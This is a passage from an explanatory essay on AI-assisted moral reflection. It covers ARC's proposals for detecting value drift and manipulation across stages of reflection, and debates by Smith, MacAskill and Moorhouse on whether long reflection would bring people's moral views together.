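Even if each stage approves the next, the first person may not approve of the last. In the example of the unnoticed daily changes, someone could pass every daily comparison and end up 365 units from where they began. ARC acknowledges that small errors at each stage could make the process go badly wrong. It replies that ordinary life is the same kind of "bucket brigade", since people's choices today always affect who they will be tomorrow, and that they can be as cautious about growing and learning as they would be without AI.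 This reply is fair as long as daily life stays roughly as it is. But if AI greatly speeds up change, people have less time to notice that something is wrong, and ARC agrees that this is a general challenge for humanity.

Manipulation is harder to handle because it may leave no trace the person can recognize. ARC imagines someone who watches a ten-second advertisement that a brilliant marketer has chosen to make them love paperclips. Five years later, they devote their life to making paperclips, and nothing in those years looks wrong to them. Beforehand, they wouldn't have cared which of many possible advertisements they saw. ARC suggests looking at how the person would have turned out after each one. If nearly every version of them dislikes a world of paperclips and only the version that saw the real advertisement approves, the system should distrust that version, even if nobody knows how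 the advertisement worked.

The example of the altered air shows that the majority can be wrong. If people stay sane in only one of a thousand possible atmospheres, the sane version is the odd one out, just as the paperclip lover was. ARC therefore adds that an argument can outweigh the majority, for instance that one set of conditions is closest to those people are adapted to. This seems sensible for air but is harder to apply to Nadia, because people disagree about whether solitude and a large library are good conditions for moral thought or a departure from normal ones.

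The plan also requires the AI system to answer questions about worlds that will never exist, and ARC thinks this could remain an unsolved problem even if its other methods work. Dai asked how anyone would find out what the final person thinks about today's decision, since that person will be busy with their own life. Copying them into a virtual room and explaining the situation would bring back the problem of people who know they are simulated. Christiano answered that, ideally, people would say only what they wanted for their own future, but he conceded that this might not fully work. Someone who came to believe an earlier stage had gone wrong might keep quiet, because choosing a different past would mean they never existed.

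### Whether reflection converges

Drift would matter less if people who reflected in different ways eventually reached the same conclusions, since later reflection would undo earlier mistakes. The philosopher Michael Smith argued in 1994 that moral debate has tended to produce agreement, which he took as evidence that informed, rational people would converge. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* assesses this argument and offers explanations of past agreement that don't involve objective morality.

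William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse raise similar doubts in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). Liberal values may have spread because of one historical wave that could easily have gone differently, because they suit industrial economies, or because countries that trade with one another have reasons to conform. For example, the Mormon Church defended polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after heavy pressure from the American government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, but their agreement with other Americans seems to come more from that pressure than from reflection.

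Present agreement may also reflect how little moral reflection anyone has done. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reflection to a walk that is at least partly random. Two people who start in the same place and each walk ten metres will still be close together, but after 100 miles they could be far apart. People now agree on the value of health and wealth largely because these help with almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of both, someone who wants as much pleasure as possible and someone who wants people's preferences satisfied will start to want different things.

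Long deliberation might bring people's moral views somewhat closer together, because much moral disagreement comes from disagreement about facts or from reasoning errors that people would admit to if someone pointed them out. Advanced AI could help with both. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that each person could eventually run billions of simulations of their own reflection, each lasting millions of years and starting from a different point, but they doubt that this would lead everyone to agree. Even two people who both accepted classical utilitarianism, the view that one should maximize total happiness, would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. If there are no objective moral facts, little would push the two towards the same answers.

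If there are objective moral facts, people would be more likely to reach shared beliefs, but most people might find the truth alien. They might then accept it without acting on it, or avoid learning it. Some people may not want open-ended reflection at all. *David Althaus's Shortform* suggests that some religious or political fanatics would regard giving up their beliefs as the greatest possible evil, and would use AI to make the world fit those beliefs.

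MacAskill and Moorhouse set a demanding target because they think only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. Their argument is strong against people converging on one detailed ideal future, but much weaker against people agreeing on what to rule out, which may be all a designer needs. They also think people could compromise without converging. For example, one group might turn the Milky Way into its ideal society while another, with very different values, used the remaining galaxies. But a compromise between several people, or several versions of one person, doesn't settle which of them drifted.

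Even full agreement among copies of a person wouldn't show that their conclusion was sound. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn of "epistemic black holes", ideas that a person is likely to adopt just by considering them, and that then make any further change of mind less likely. If a thousand copies of Nadia all came to care only about insects, they might all have found a good argument, or one copy might have found an irresistible bad one and passed it on. Keeping some copies isolated from the rest would help distinguish these cases, because an idea that had merely spread wouldn't reach them. But isolation wouldn't help if Nadia had a weakness that led every copy to the same bad argument independently, and the isolated copies would have no one to point out their mistakes.
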